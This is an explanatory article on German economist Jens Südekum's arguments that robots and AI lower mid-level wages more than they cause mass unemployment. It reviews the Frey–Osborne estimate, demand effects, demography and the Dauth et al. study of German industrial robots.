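# Jens Südekum on AI, automation and the future of work in Germany

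## Who Südekum is and how he entered the debate

Jens Südekum (born 24 August 1975 in Goslar) is a German economist. He holds the chair of international economics at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, and since June 2025 he has been an unpaid adviser to the federal finance minister, Lars Klingbeil of the Social Democrats (SPD). Much of his research examines how foreign trade and, in later work, industrial robots affect jobs and wages in particular places.

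That work led him to a position on automation, which he explained most fully to German audiences in 2018 and 2019. He did not expect robots or software to cause mass unemployment, but he did expect wages in the middle of the scale to stagnate or fall while profits and the earnings of the highly qualified rose. He also reported that industries with many robots had been creating fewer jobs for young people. In 2023 he said he did not expect mass unemployment from artificial intelligence either.

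### From trade to robots

Südekum studied economics in Göttingen and at the University of California, Los Angeles. His 2003 Göttingen doctorate was on economic disparities between regions of the European Union, according to *Professor Jens Südekum*, a profile by the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of Germany's federal employment agency. He worked briefly for the IAB, then became a junior professor in Konstanz. A CV from the Bundesbank (2018) lists a visiting post in Mainz in the winter of 2006–07 and a full professorship at Duisburg-Essen from October 2007. In April 2014 he moved to the Institute for Competition Economics (DICE) at the university in Düsseldorf.

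The publication list in DICE's *Prof. Dr. Jens Südekum* shows that his research moved from trade to robots. In 2014 he, Wolfgang Dauth and Sebastian Findeisen published a paper on German labour markets and the rise of "the East and the Far East", meaning Eastern Europe and China. The three published an article on trade and manufacturing jobs in 2017 and another on how Germany adjusted to globalisation in 2021. Also in 2021, they and Nicole Woessner published "The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots". That study had been in circulation since 2017, and nearly everything Südekum has told the public about robots is based on it. He also wrote a 2020 discussion paper with Joel Stiebale and Woessner on robots and European superstar firms, the few most productive companies, which pull ahead of the rest and pay out a small part of their revenue as wages.

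One of Südekum's findings on trade probably shaped how he read the later alarm about robots. In the United States, the decline of manufacturing had become a theme of the 2016 presidential campaign. In January 2017 the Bonn labour economics institute IZA reported, in the headline of a summary of his research, that globalisation had slowed the loss of industrial jobs in Germany. The summary appears on *Jens Suedekum*, IZA's page of articles about his work. So when he turned to automation, he had already seen globalisation do less damage to German employment than the American debate would have suggested. That finding is not evidence about robots, but it helps explain why he looked for German data before accepting a forecast.

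### Advisory posts

Südekum has held two posts close to the federal government, at different ministries. In 2020 Peter Altmaier, the Christian Democrat who was then economics minister, appointed him to the ministry's Scientific Advisory Board. The board chooses its own subjects and gives its advice independently, in letters and expert opinions, according to DICE's *Professor Dr Jens Suedekum appointed to the BMWi Scientific Advisory Board*.

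Finance Minister Klingbeil made Südekum his "Personal Representative for Macroeconomic Development", covering macroeconomic and fiscal policy. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Jens Südekum becomes personal advisor to Finance Minister Klingbeil* describes the role as honorary, independent and outside the ministry. He still teaches, though fewer courses, and his seat on the economics ministry's board is suspended for as long as he advises Klingbeil. The economist Carsten Brzeski (2025), in his Dutch column *Een golf van economen* of 13 June, put the appointment in the previous week. A news report of November 2026, *Ökonom wirft AfD-Führung wirtschaftspolitisches Theaterspiel vor*, still described Südekum as Klingbeil's adviser.

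His other affiliations lean towards organised labour and social democracy. He sits on the scientific advisory council of the Hans Böckler Foundation, which belongs to the German trade union confederation, and since 2019 on that of the Institute for Employment Research. In December 2026 the Austrian Social Democrats' parliamentary group and the party's academy gave him the main Kurt Rothschild Prize for economic writing. The exceptions include Altmaier's appointment and a seat he has held since 2018 on a foreign trade council of the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia, which Christian Democrats led when he joined.

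He also has an unusually large audience for an academic economist. The research firm Media Tenor ranked him eighth among Germany's most influential economists in a list for the Initiative Neue Soziale Marktwirtschaft, an employer-funded lobby group. Scientific relevance made up 40% of the score, and the rest came from media presence, political influence and social media. According to DICE's *Jens Südekum in the top 10 most influencing economists*, he scored particularly well on political influence and media presence.

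### What he said, and to whom

Südekum's earliest talk on the subject with surviving slides was on 8 May 2018 in Düsseldorf, at a careers forum run by the German-Japanese business association DJW. The slides, *Digitalisierung und demografischer Wandel* (2018) ("Digitalisation and demographic change"), include covers of the news magazine Der Spiegel from 1964, 1978 and 2016 about robots taking jobs. On another slide, he makes fun of the German press for predicting mass unemployment on Mondays and a shortage of skilled workers on Fridays. An outline slide, apparently left over from a different lecture, lists regional disparities, globalisation and automation, which is roughly the order in which he researched them.

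Three months later he set out the argument in full in *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit* (2018) ("Digitalisation and the future of work"), a paper of about thirty pages. It appeared in IZA's German-language series for policy research and discussion, and WPZ, a Vienna policy centre, also published it. He wrote it for people who make or discuss economic policy, and about half of it concerns what governments should do. The motto on its first page comes from the American labour economist Richard Freeman: "Who owns the robots, rules the world". On 7 August 2018 IZA published an article about the paper, titled "Who owns the robots?"

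This is the most complete statement of his views on work and technology. Its age matters because later sections rely heavily on it. Its robot data cover 1994 to 2014, and it treats artificial intelligence as a future development that might worsen the wage effects.

On 18 November 2018, Südekum brought the dispute to a general readership in the national newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ). He was responding to Richard David Precht, a philosopher and bestselling author who had predicted mass unemployment on a scale the Federal Republic had never seen. Südekum in effect asked him to stop making that prediction. Six months later, he opened a talk by showing Precht's statement and his own side by side.

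Südekum gave that talk on 23 May 2019 to the annual congress of ZVEI, the German electrical industry association. His audience now consisted of the firms that make and use the machines. His slides, *Digitalisierung und Arbeitsmärkte im Wettbewerb der Systeme* (2019), ranked their industry fifth of 72 in Germany for robot use. He also widened the subject from workers to the technology race between the United States and China and Europe's place in it. He ended by saying that industrial strategy means investment strategy, and warned against protecting traditional firms or loosening merger rules.

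Südekum's next statement came in the spring of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, when the public broadcaster SWR interviewed him about artificial intelligence. *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a teaching sheet from TH Wildau, a technical university near Berlin, reproduces a summary that the news programme Tagesschau published on 30 April. He again saw no threat of mass unemployment, but granted that some occupations consist largely of work that the technology can replace quite well. His answer, given for a broadcast audience, was short and much less detailed than the 2018 paper.

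In October 2025, Entenmann and Wörtz (2025) interviewed him for the magazine Mut about the state of the German economy, including "the AI revolution" (*We can win the second half*). Otherwise his public statements since 2024 have mostly concerned growth, debt and investment. He appears to have made no public statement on AI and jobs since the 2018 paper that is as detailed. He set out his case before there were systems that could carry out long pieces of office or programming work on their own, so the older texts are not his verdict on them.

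### Researcher and adviser

Südekum made all the statements on work up to 2023 as a researcher. He signed the 2018 paper with his university and IZA affiliations, seven years before Klingbeil appointed him. His public remarks since June 2025 require more care in distinguishing what he says as a researcher from what he says as Klingbeil's appointee.

Südekum spoke as an adviser in an interview with the news site ntv, defending a government reform agenda that he had helped to draft, according to osna.fm's *German Economic Reforms Aim to Double Growth Potential, Economist Says*. He called it realistic that Germany's potential growth, the rate the economy can sustain, would double from roughly 0.5% to 1% through more people in work, longer working hours, new technology and investment. His role in drafting the agenda is a reason to treat the forecast with caution, but it still shows something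 of his view of technology, since he describes a shortage of workers and includes new technology in the remedy.

Some of Südekum's other remarks are harder to assign to either his ministerial or his academic role. When the government declined to renew the economist Ulrike Malmendier's term on its council of economic experts, he told the newspaper Rheinische Post that this sent a poor signal to the scientific community. osna.fm's headline, *Klingbeil Adviser Warns of Scientific Fallout*, identified him by his ministerial role, but he was criticising a decision by the government he advises. This suggests that he has some of the independence his job description gives him. He also still publishes research under his academic title alone. His author page on the political website Social Europe, *Jens Südekum*, lists an article he wrote with three colleagues, which reports that targeted infrastructure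 spending slows the growth of the far-right AfD's vote in regions under economic pressure.

Südekum has carried at least one part of his 2018 answer to automation, public investment, into government. At the Düsseldorf careers forum that year, he proposed a "Future Fund for Germany", funded from sources such as inheritance taxes and bonds, and called it unreasonable to balance the federal budget at the expense of infrastructure. In 2025 he helped to design the €500 billion special fund for infrastructure and climate protection, along with a reform of the debt brake, the constitutional limit on government borrowing. The Rothschild Prize honoured this work, according to APA-OTS's *Kurt-Rothschild-Preisträger Jens Südekum* (2026).

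### The terms of the argument

Like most labour economists, Südekum starts from the idea that an occupation is a bundle of tasks. His example in the 2018 paper is a gardener. A robot can easily mow the lawn, but breeding flowers and designing a garden are much harder or far more expensive to automate. The gardener's *substitution potential* is the share of these tasks that existing technology could perform, whether or not anyone uses it. An occupation can therefore have a high substitution potential and still employ as many people as before, with workers dividing their day differently among tasks.

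*Labour demand* is how much work firms want to hire at a given wage, and *labour supply* is how much work people offer at that wage. If machines reduce labour demand, firms want fewer hours of work at every wage. Wages then fall until firms want to hire everyone willing to work at the going rate, or, if wages can't adjust, people lose their jobs. The same technological shock can therefore lower pay or cause unemployment, and much of Südekum's disagreement with Precht is about which to expect. The outcome also depends on labour supply, because when large age groups retire, fewer people look for work and a given fall in demand does less harm to those who remain.

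The *wage share* (Lohnquote) is the part of national income paid as wages, as opposed to profits and other income from capital. With an average wage *w*, a number of workers *L* and a national income *Y*, it equals

*wL / Y*, or, written differently, *w / (Y/L)*.

In the second form, *Y/L* is income per worker, a simple measure of productivity, so the wage share falls whenever productivity grows faster than the average wage. If wages make up 70% of income, and productivity rises by 10% while the average wage rises by 4%, the share drops to about 66%, even if every worker is better paid and nobody has been dismissed. This is why Südekum can report that robots destroyed no jobs on balance and still see a problem. Ownership of firms and capital is highly concentrated, as he noted in his 2018 slides, so a shift from wages to profits also makes households more unequal.

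Most of Südekum's proposals aim to change the *primary distribution*, which is how markets divide income before taxes and transfers.

### The German setting

Three German institutions affect who loses out when a firm automates. The first is the apprenticeship, through which a large part of each generation enters work. Apprentices train in a firm for two to three and a half years while attending a vocational school, and they qualify for one particular occupation. An industry can shrink by offering fewer apprenticeships and waiting for its older staff to retire. This hurts *entrants*, people starting their first job or apprenticeship, but doesn't show up in the count of layoffs.

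Incumbent workers, those already employed when the technology arrives, have more protection. Employees in any workplace with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council. Management must consult it before every dismissal and needs its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees. In larger firms the council can also negotiate compensation when a reorganisation costs jobs. These rules allow automation but make dismissal slower and more expensive, so moving a machine operator to another task in the same plant becomes relatively attractive.

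Collective bargaining largely determines pay. Unions and employers' associations negotiate wages for whole industries, usually region by region, and the state stays out of it apart from setting a minimum wage. These agreements cover about half of all employees. They affect the wage share, which holds steady only if negotiated pay keeps up with productivity. They also affect whether workers face lower wages or lost jobs, since a firm cannot simply cut an agreed wage when a machine gets cheaper. German economists still consider such rules when they discuss AI. The symposium in the journal Wirtschaftsdienst that includes Kroeger's *Arbeitsmarkt im Wandel* (2025) covers collective bargaining law and working time together with AI and the ageing of the workforce.

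## Why he rejects the forecast of mass unemployment

Serious arguments supported Precht's prediction, and most of them came from the United States. In his 2018 paper, Südekum chose two American authors to represent them: Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, and the journalist Kevin Drum. Drum expected self-driving trucks by 2025 at the latest, machines that could compose operas and perform heart surgery soon afterwards, and eventually machines that could do every kind of work. In 2021 Ford forecast that AI and robots would replace many lawyers, radiologists and software developers and cause a period of structural unemployment, as Bugdalle and Schnabl (2026) note in *Droht durch KI-Massenarbeitslosigkeit?*, a paper for the research institute of the asset manager Flossbach von Storch.

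Südekum points out that people have always feared mass unemployment from new technology and have always been wrong. His examples go back to Aristotle and to Elizabeth I, who turned down the inventor of a knitting machine because it would make beggars of her subjects. But he doesn't rely on this history, because Ford and Drum know it too and think this time is different. In a 1983 speech, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, whose labour on farms had become largely dispensable with steam engines and tractors. His comparison shows why the past may be a poor guide, since horses had worked on farms for centuries before tractors did the job for less.

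Newer versions of the forecast focus on office work. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would automate half of all entry-level office jobs (Reinboth 2026, *KI klaut dir erst mal nicht den Job*). Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2026 that he did not expect a "job apocalypse" of this kind. The argument in 2018 was mostly about one number, 47%.

### What the 47% measures

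The 47% figure comes from a study that two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2017. They had task descriptions for 702 American occupations, and machine learning experts judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do the work in 70 of them, given enough data. The experts decided that it could in 37, including insurance clerks, and could not in 33, including kindergarten teachers. Frey and Osborne then estimated how these judgments depended on the tasks in each occupation, and used the result to calculate an automation potential for all 702. They classed occupations that scored at least 70% as high-risk. These occupations employed 47% of American workers.

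Südekum describes the result as 47% of all *occupations*. This is a slip, since occupations differ greatly in size, but it doesn't affect his objections. He calls the 70% threshold arbitrary and complains that many journalists took the figure to mean that nearly half of all jobs would soon disappear. Frey and Osborne had estimated only what machines could do.

The labour economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2020), whose article *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit* has the same title as Südekum's paper, argue that even the estimate of technical potential is too high. Frey and Osborne assume that everyone in an occupation does the same tasks, but two bookkeepers may do quite different work, and one may do much that is hard to automate. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used survey data on what individual workers do, the high-risk share fell to 9% in the United States and 12% in Germany.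 When they instead assigned each worker the typical tasks of their occupation, their model gave 38% for the United States. Most of the gap from Frey and Osborne's estimate therefore comes from differences between people in the same occupation, and only a small part from the new data and method.

Like the 47%, the 12% is not a forecast. It relies on the same expert judgments, which predate generative AI, and the measured substitution potential of German occupations has risen since, most steeply among the highly qualified. Südekum's case would be weak if it depended on that potential staying low, but it depends much more on whether automation that is technically possible leads to dismissals.

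### From a possible machine to a lost job

His favourite example is the cook. Frey and Osborne's method gives cooks an automation potential of 96%, but Südekum pointed out in his Düsseldorf slides that cooks were not among the 70 occupations the experts assessed, so the figure comes entirely from extrapolation. It has some basis, since prototype robots can prepare demanding meals on their own. But people still did the cooking in "99.9%" of restaurants, by his count, and he saw no decline in the number of cooks. Firms choose the method that brings the most profit over time at the wages and prices they expect, and a cooking robot was too expensive for most restaurants.

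Südekum drew on evidence across occupations from Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes of the IAB, who applied a modified version of Frey and Osborne's method to Germany. They found high substitution potentials in manufacturing, logistics and various business services. They compared these potentials with actual employment from 2013 to 2016 and found an extremely weak statistical relationship. The more exposed occupations had not done noticeably worse.

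This is good evidence against reading a substitution potential as a count of coming job losses, but poor evidence about the long run, because three years is a short time for firms to replace equipment and the German labour market was strong in those years. Südekum anticipates this objection, noting that robot prices could fall until every restaurant can afford one, and that truck drivers and insurance clerks could be in the same position as cooks.

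Firms also face obstacles other than price. Arntz and colleagues cite a survey in which German firms estimated that about 10% of their office equipment and 5% of their production equipment used the newest networked technology in 2016. Firms often have to reorganise and train people before a new system pays off, and some uses raise legal questions, such as who is liable when a driverless car crashes. The economists also suspect that modest German wage growth had made automation less attractive. Many of these obstacles delay adoption without reducing its eventual effect. The delay gives workers time to adjust, which is important to the argument about wages below.

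Südekum next argues that machines take over tasks and leave the rest of the occupation to people, who become more productive at it. He uses a gardener as an example. Bank staff are a better test because cash machines have been around for decades. Arntz and colleagues recount that the machines took over one of the staff's typical tasks, yet the number of bank staff grew because they had more time for business customers. The three economists add that when computers spread, very little of the decline in routine work came from routine jobs disappearing. Most of it came from people in nearly all occupations changing what they did.

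Even so, a firm can lose jobs without any occupation disappearing. If ten clerks each save a fifth of their time, eight can do the old work, and the firm may not replace the next two who retire. Südekum accepts that jobs can be lost this way, since fewer people may be enough for the creative tasks and maintenance that remain. Whether the firm still needs ten clerks depends on whether its customers bring it more work.

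### Cheaper products and new demand

When a machine raises productivity, each unit costs less to make. Competing firms then lower their prices, and customers buy more. How much more they buy depends on the *price elasticity of demand*. At an elasticity of 1, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1%.

The effect on employment depends heavily on the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose productivity rises by 25%, so that each unit takes 20% less labour. If labour is the only cost, wages stay the same and firms pass on the whole saving, the price also falls by 20%. With a constant *ε*, sales then rise by a factor of 1.25^*ε*. Because each worker produces 1.25 times as much, employment changes by a factor of 1.25^(*ε* − 1).

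| Elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | 0 |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

The same machine therefore eliminates a ninth of the jobs in one industry and adds about as many in another. Südekum writes that the decisive question is whether people all over the world already have so much that demand no longer responds enough to price, and that he knows of no evidence for this. He is asking the pessimists to prove more than they need to. In the first row of the table, customers still want more and buy 12% more, but jobs disappear anyway.

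He could have given a better answer by pointing to the money customers save. In that first row they buy 12% more units at a 20% lower price, so they spend about 11% less on the product in total. They can spend the difference on other things, which somebody has to make. According to Bugdalle and Schnabl, John Stuart Mill described this process in 1848, in which productivity gains lowered prices, demand rose, and new firms and whole new industries appeared. An industry can therefore shrink for decades while total employment holds up, as long as the other things people buy still take human work to produce.

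Südekum illustrates the demand effect with Amazon, which increased its warehouse robots from 1,400 to 45,000 between 2014 and 2017 and tripled its staff. He argues that the robots made the company more productive, which lowered prices and brought in more orders, so Amazon needed more workers. The example shows that a company can add robots and workers at the same time. But it is weak evidence about retail as a whole, because Amazon also took customers from other shops, and its figures don't include the jobs lost there. When Südekum repeated the argument in 2019, he noted that the effect was especially strong in superstar firms. Those are the firms most likely to grow at the expense of others.

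Another difficulty is that the calculation assumes competition forces firms to pass on their savings, but dominant "superstar firms" can keep part of them. If the price in the illustration falls by only 10%, employment drops by about 6% even at an elasticity of 1.5. The owners keep the rest of the savings as profit, and whether new jobs follow depends on how they spend or invest it.

### New occupations

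Südekum also expects technology to create new occupations. In 2018 he pointed out that the IAB's classification included several that were unknown thirty years earlier, and that new occupations tended to grow faster than old ones. His example on the slides is the interface designer. But he wrote that new fields of work might not grow fast enough to take in everyone who was no longer needed elsewhere.

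In his 2019 talk Südekum cited a World Economic Forum survey of 313 companies with 15 million employees, from which the Forum extrapolated that 75 million jobs would disappear and 133 million new ones would appear. These figures reflect companies' expectations, and nobody can yet count the jobs in occupations that do not exist yet. One of his slides listed customer advisers among the workers companies would be looking for. Five years later the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that AI would take over two out of three customer service tasks and replace 700 positions. According to Reinboth, Klarna is now hiring people for customer service again. The 2019 list may still prove right about customer advisers, but AI reached their work sooner than it implied.

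### Fewer people looking for work

Mass unemployment would require labour demand to fall by more than labour supply. Südekum cites a projection in which the German workforce shrinks from about 45 million to under 40 million by 2060. Apart from immigration, he considers this much easier to predict than the effects of technology, because anyone born in Germany who will start work around 2040 was already alive or about to be born at the time. In Japan, where the projections are worse, he found little public fear of technological unemployment. People there were developing robots, even for nursing and elderly care, to make up for the shortage of workers.

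A fall from 45 to 40 million is about 11%, which happens to match the job loss in the first row of the table. Demography could therefore absorb a shock of roughly that size, but only over four decades. If a technology had the same effect in five years, most of those 5 million workers would still be in the labour market.

They would also need to be the right workers for the vacant jobs. *Die Arbeit, die nicht wiederkommt* (Fersen 2026) quotes figures showing that Germany had shortages in 157 occupations in 2025, mainly in care, health, construction and the trades. As Fersen puts it, a clerk who loses her job doesn't become a nurse overnight, so vacancies and unemployment can rise together for a while. Südekum himself called the outcome of the race between technology and demography unforeseeable, a more cautious position than the one he took against Precht in the newspaper.

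### Wages before jobs

His argument therefore depends heavily on its last step. Südekum assumes the worst case, in which labour demand falls by more than the workforce shrinks. Even then, he writes, "simple economic logic" leads to lower wages, not mass unemployment. Lower wages make people more attractive to firms compared with machines, so some automation is no longer profitable and some jobs survive.

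The argument requires wages that can fall, but the minimum wage and collective agreements limit how far they can. If an hour of someone's work brings in €12 and the minimum is €14, the job disappears. On collective agreements, Südekum replies that German unions have often put job security ahead of pay, and that many agreements contain opening clauses that let a firm in difficulty depart from them. He thinks something similar happened when robots arrived. This is plausible for skilled workers in a car plant with a strong works council, but it doesn't help people who already earn the minimum wage.

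Keynes had a more general objection, which Bugdalle and Schnabl recall in connection with slumps. Workers resist cuts in the amount on their payslip, so wages fall slowly and unemployment can last. Inflation can lower real wages without such cuts, but it takes time. If pay stays frozen while prices rise by 2% a year, its purchasing power drops by about 9% in five years. The labour market could adjust to a slow decline in demand this way. If demand fell as far in a single year, employers would probably dismiss people before real wages had adjusted. Südekum says that wages and prices adjust in the medium to long run, so there could still be several bad years before they do.

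Südekum also concedes that some people will stop working altogether if the market wage falls below the lowest pay they will accept. He says this "is something different from involuntary unemployment", but admits that the distinction may sound hair-splitting or even cynical. Economists do draw it, and official statistics count only people who are looking for work as unemployed. But Precht was warning about a society in which many people have no work. If a fifth of working-age Germans gave up on jobs that no longer paid enough, the unemployment rate might hardly move, and most people would still say that Precht had been right. The share of people in work and the hours they work would be a fairer test of the forecast.

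Some writers well to Südekum's left now share his view that falling wages are the main danger. Teles (2026) states his conclusion in the title of his article for the socialist magazine Jacobin, *KI nimmt uns nicht die Jobs, sondern die Löhne* ("AI isn't taking our jobs, it's taking our wages"). He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys in the short run, and employers to use it to devalue work and hold down pay. Südekum attributes the pressure on wages to supply and demand, while Teles attributes it to the power of employers, but neither expects the jobs to disappear soon.

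### If machines also do the new tasks

Nearly every step of the argument so far depends on people remaining better than machines at something customers want. Axel Fersen disputes this assumption in his November 2026 essay for the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, a circle named after a Social Democratic politician. He argues that earlier technology took over only part of human work, first muscle power and later office routines. The remaining work became more valuable, and new occupations developed from it. Now AI is moving into mental work as a whole, and robots that can learn are moving into manual work. In his view, once machines also do the new tasks more cheaply than people, new work will no longer make up for the jobs lost.

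Fersen does not dispute that the balance holds today. *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* (Ketheeswaran, 2026) reports no general fall in German employment from AI, only a small but growing negative effect among the young. Forecasters also expect the balance to last for some time. Andrea Nahles, who heads the Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate 800,000 jobs within 15 years and create about as many, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nahles* (2026). Fersen replies that the new jobs come mainly from new business models and will last only as long as those businesses need people. The forecasts therefore assume that machines will not be able to run the new businesses too, which is the point in dispute.

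This objection challenges Südekum's central argument. In 2018 he saw no reason to think that AI would affect the labour market in a fundamentally different way from industrial robots. He appears not to have answered Fersen's version of the objection in public, but his paper contains the beginning of an answer. It says that people will concentrate on the tasks in which they have a *comparative advantage*, which they can have even if machines are better at everything.

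Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 20 contracts or design 10 gardens, and a person can check one contract or design two gardens. The machine is far better at both, but in the 12 minutes it needs to design two gardens, it could check four contracts. If machine time is scarce, it makes sense to leave the gardens to the person and keep the machine on contracts. Fersen concedes this when he writes that human work remains worthwhile as long as machines are scarce and expensive.

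The example also limits the wage, because nobody will pay more for an hour of a person's work than the cost of the 12 minutes of machine time it saves. If the machine costs €100 an hour, the limit is €20. If the machine's cost falls to €10 an hour, the limit is €2. The person still has work to do, but couldn't live on that wage at today's prices, and a minimum wage would rule the job out.

Prices would fall too, so the €2 would still buy four contract checks, as the €20 did. Rent and food are different because they depend on land and energy, which the machines also need. A horse could still pull a plough in 1950, and a farmer would have used it at some wage, but that wage no longer covered its oats.

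## What robots did to German workers, and whether AI repeats it

In 2018, Südekum told Germans that machines would lower wages before they caused unemployment. He could draw on *German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017), a working paper he co-wrote, which estimated how industrial robots affected jobs and pay in Germany between 1994 and 2014. The journal version by the same four economists, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021), revised several of the results he had been quoting.

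Germany was a good place to look for harm to workers from robots. In 1994 it had almost two industrial robots per thousand workers, four times as many as the United States. By 2014 it had 7.6 per thousand, compared with 1.6 in the US. About a quarter of its employees still worked in manufacturing, compared with less than 9% in the US, so there were many jobs that robots could replace.

### How the study works

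The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, which surveys the firms that sell robots and covers about 90% of the world market. A machine counts as a robot if its owner can reprogram it for several manual tasks, such as welding or packaging, and it needs no operator. Conveyor belts and office software don't count. The job and wage figures come from social security records, which leave out civil servants and the self-employed but let the economists follow the same person for twenty years.

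Nobody recorded how many robots each county had. Dauth and colleagues therefore predicted each county's exposure from its mix of industries in 1994:

*exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of the county's workers) × (robots the industry added nationally per 1,000 workers)*

In a hypothetical county, 20% of workers make cars, 30% produce food and the rest work in industries without robots. If carmakers added 100 robots per thousand workers and food producers added 5, the county's exposure would be 0.2 × 100 + 0.3 × 5 = 21.5. The actual average across Germany's 402 counties was 4.6, and Wolfsburg, where Volkswagen builds cars, was among the highest. The economists compared employment growth in counties with high and low exposure, allowing for differences in the workforce, the broad industry mix, trade with China and Eastern Europe, and investment in computers.

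This comparison could still mislead. If customers want more German cars, carmakers buy robots and hire people at the same time, and the robots appear to create jobs. The economists therefore used only the part of German exposure that they could predict from robot purchases in the same industries in seven other European countries. A boom limited to German carmakers wouldn't show up in Spanish or Swedish purchases, but a better welding robot would. The method works less well if the same industry booms across Europe.

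They also compared individuals. For the journal version, they followed 720,562 people aged 22 to 44 who worked in manufacturing in 1994, and recorded their jobs and earnings until 2014, whether or not they stayed in manufacturing.

### Factory jobs and service jobs

In 2018, Südekum told German readers that firms had installed about 131,000 robots over the twenty years and that each had replaced just over two manufacturing jobs. That came to roughly 275,000 jobs, almost 23% of the total decline in manufacturing employment. New jobs outside manufacturing, mostly in business services such as IT, cleaning and security, made up for all the jobs lost to robots. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had used the same regional approach to study the United States and found that each robot there reduced *total* employment by three to six jobs.

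In the journal version, the loss is 1.7 factory jobs per robot, which would come to about 223,000 jobs for the same number of robots. In the online appendix, Dauth and colleagues get a loss of 1.4 from a simpler estimate that doesn't use the other countries' purchases. Both estimates have a wide margin of error. Counties with similar industries tend to have good and bad years together, so the 402 counties provide less independent information than they seem to. The economists added a stricter calculation to allow for this, and it implies a 95% range from roughly four jobs lost to half a job gained per robot.

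The finding on total employment is similarly uncertain. The central estimate is a gain of 0.3 jobs per robot, but the data also fit anything from a loss of nearly two to a gain of more than two. The evidence supports saying that the study found no loss, which is a weaker claim than Südekum's 2018 statement that robots had not affected the total number of jobs.

The gain in service jobs also depended heavily on car making. Dauth and colleagues found that robots in car making and robots in other industries reduced factory employment at about the same rate, but the estimated gain in service jobs was about ten times as large for robots in car making. The economists suspect that productivity rose especially fast in that industry, and that Germany's large export market made the higher productivity worth more. An industry with less room to increase sales might not create the same demand for services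 around it.

### What comparing regions leaves out

The study compares counties more exposed to robots with less exposed ones, so it does not capture effects that robots have on all counties equally.

Suppose two counties have 10,000 jobs each, and only the first has robots. The first county loses 500 factory jobs and gains 500 service jobs. Its car plant also wins orders from an older plant in the second county, which cuts 300 jobs. Employment has fallen 3% in the second county and hasn't changed in the first, so comparing them makes robots look good for employment, although the two counties together have lost 300 jobs. The comparison can also understate the benefits of robots. If the car plant's profits pay for 200 new jobs in each county, it misses all 400.

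Extrapolating from the counties to 275,000 jobs nationwide requires assuming that such effects are small or cancel out. Dauth and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that regional designs have known limits for estimating national totals. A recent American paper, *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026), describes their result more carefully than Südekum did, as no net loss of employment "at the local level".

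Their own figures show how a local gain can overstate a national one. About 29% of the additional service jobs in exposed counties went to people who had worked in a different region in 1994. Some of them may have left jobs that somebody else then filled, but others may only have moved employment from one county to another.

### Who kept a job and who never got one

The economists also used the records to split the change in employment by where people had been in 1994. The table shows the effect of one more robot per thousand workers, as a percentage of the sector's employment in 1994.

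| Position in 1994 | Effect on manufacturing jobs | Effect on other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| In the sector, and still at the same plant in 2014 | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| In the sector, but at another plant in 2014 | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25 | +0.57 |
| In the region's other sector | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Working in another region | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Not employed | −0.09 | +0.05 |
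| Total | −0.47 | +0.72 |

Incumbent workers in exposed counties were *more* likely to stay at their plant. Südekum bases his statement that robots did not lead to dismissals on this finding. About three quarters of the increase came from people who had changed occupation within the plant. Südekum mentions production workers who moved into maintenance or sales. But incumbents who left their plant had more trouble finding another factory job, and this slightly outweighed the gain from staying.

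In 2017 the economists attributed the decline in manufacturing jobs "solely" to fewer openings for entrants. In the journal version's figures, entrants account for just over half of the decline. The rest comes from incumbents who left manufacturing and from people who would otherwise have joined it from unemployment or other sectors. Entrants are still the largest group affected, and most of the new service jobs also went to them. The person who typically loses out in this study is therefore a school leaver who starts in a service firm but would have been hired by a factory if there were no robots.

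Labour market institutions probably explain part of this. In regions with above-average union membership, workers' tendency to stay at the same plant was twice as strong as elsewhere, and the loss of manufacturing jobs was about a third as large. The regions may differ in other ways, and the estimates are imprecise, but the pattern is what one would expect if dismissals are expensive and firms cut hiring instead.

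The journal version adds a finding on education that Südekum could not yet report in 2018. In counties with more robots, the share of workers under 30 with a university degree rose faster, and the share with an apprenticeship fell. The difference between a county at the 75th percentile of robot exposure and one at the 25th was about a third of a percentage point for degrees and slightly less for apprenticeships. Dauth and colleagues interpret this as young people adapting, and think new workers may even have gained in the long run. Some of the change could also come from graduates moving to these counties, since the figures compare each county's young workforce at two dates.

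### Pay and the wage share

Südekum's warning about the wages of workers with mid-level qualifications came from the working paper. In 2018 he reported that robots had raised the earnings of graduates, especially in research and management, and had no measurable effect on unskilled workers. People with a completed apprenticeship, almost 75% of the industrial workforce, had suffered moderate earnings losses.

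The journal version supports a narrower claim. Dauth and colleagues found the clearest losses among machine operators. Over twenty years, an operator in an industry at the 75th percentile of robot exposure earned less in total than one at the 25th percentile. The gap was about 41% of one year's pay, or an average of about 2% a year. Occupation predicted losses better than education did. When the economists grouped workers by education, the estimated losses were about the same for the unskilled and those with an apprenticeship. The estimate for graduates was positive but too imprecise for the economists to see evidence of a general advantage for the better educated.

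His idea that unions and works councils traded pay for job security fits some of these numbers. Across all occupations, the more exposed worker spent about 30 more days in employment over the twenty years and earned about a month's pay less, though neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The same worker stayed 171 days longer with their original employer and earned an additional 43% of a year's pay there, slightly less than 171 days' pay at the 1994 wage. The economists emphasise that those who stayed moved into better-paid occupations, but on these figures the longer stay is enough to explain the gain. People who had to change employers did worse, which widened the gap between workers who had started out in similar positions.

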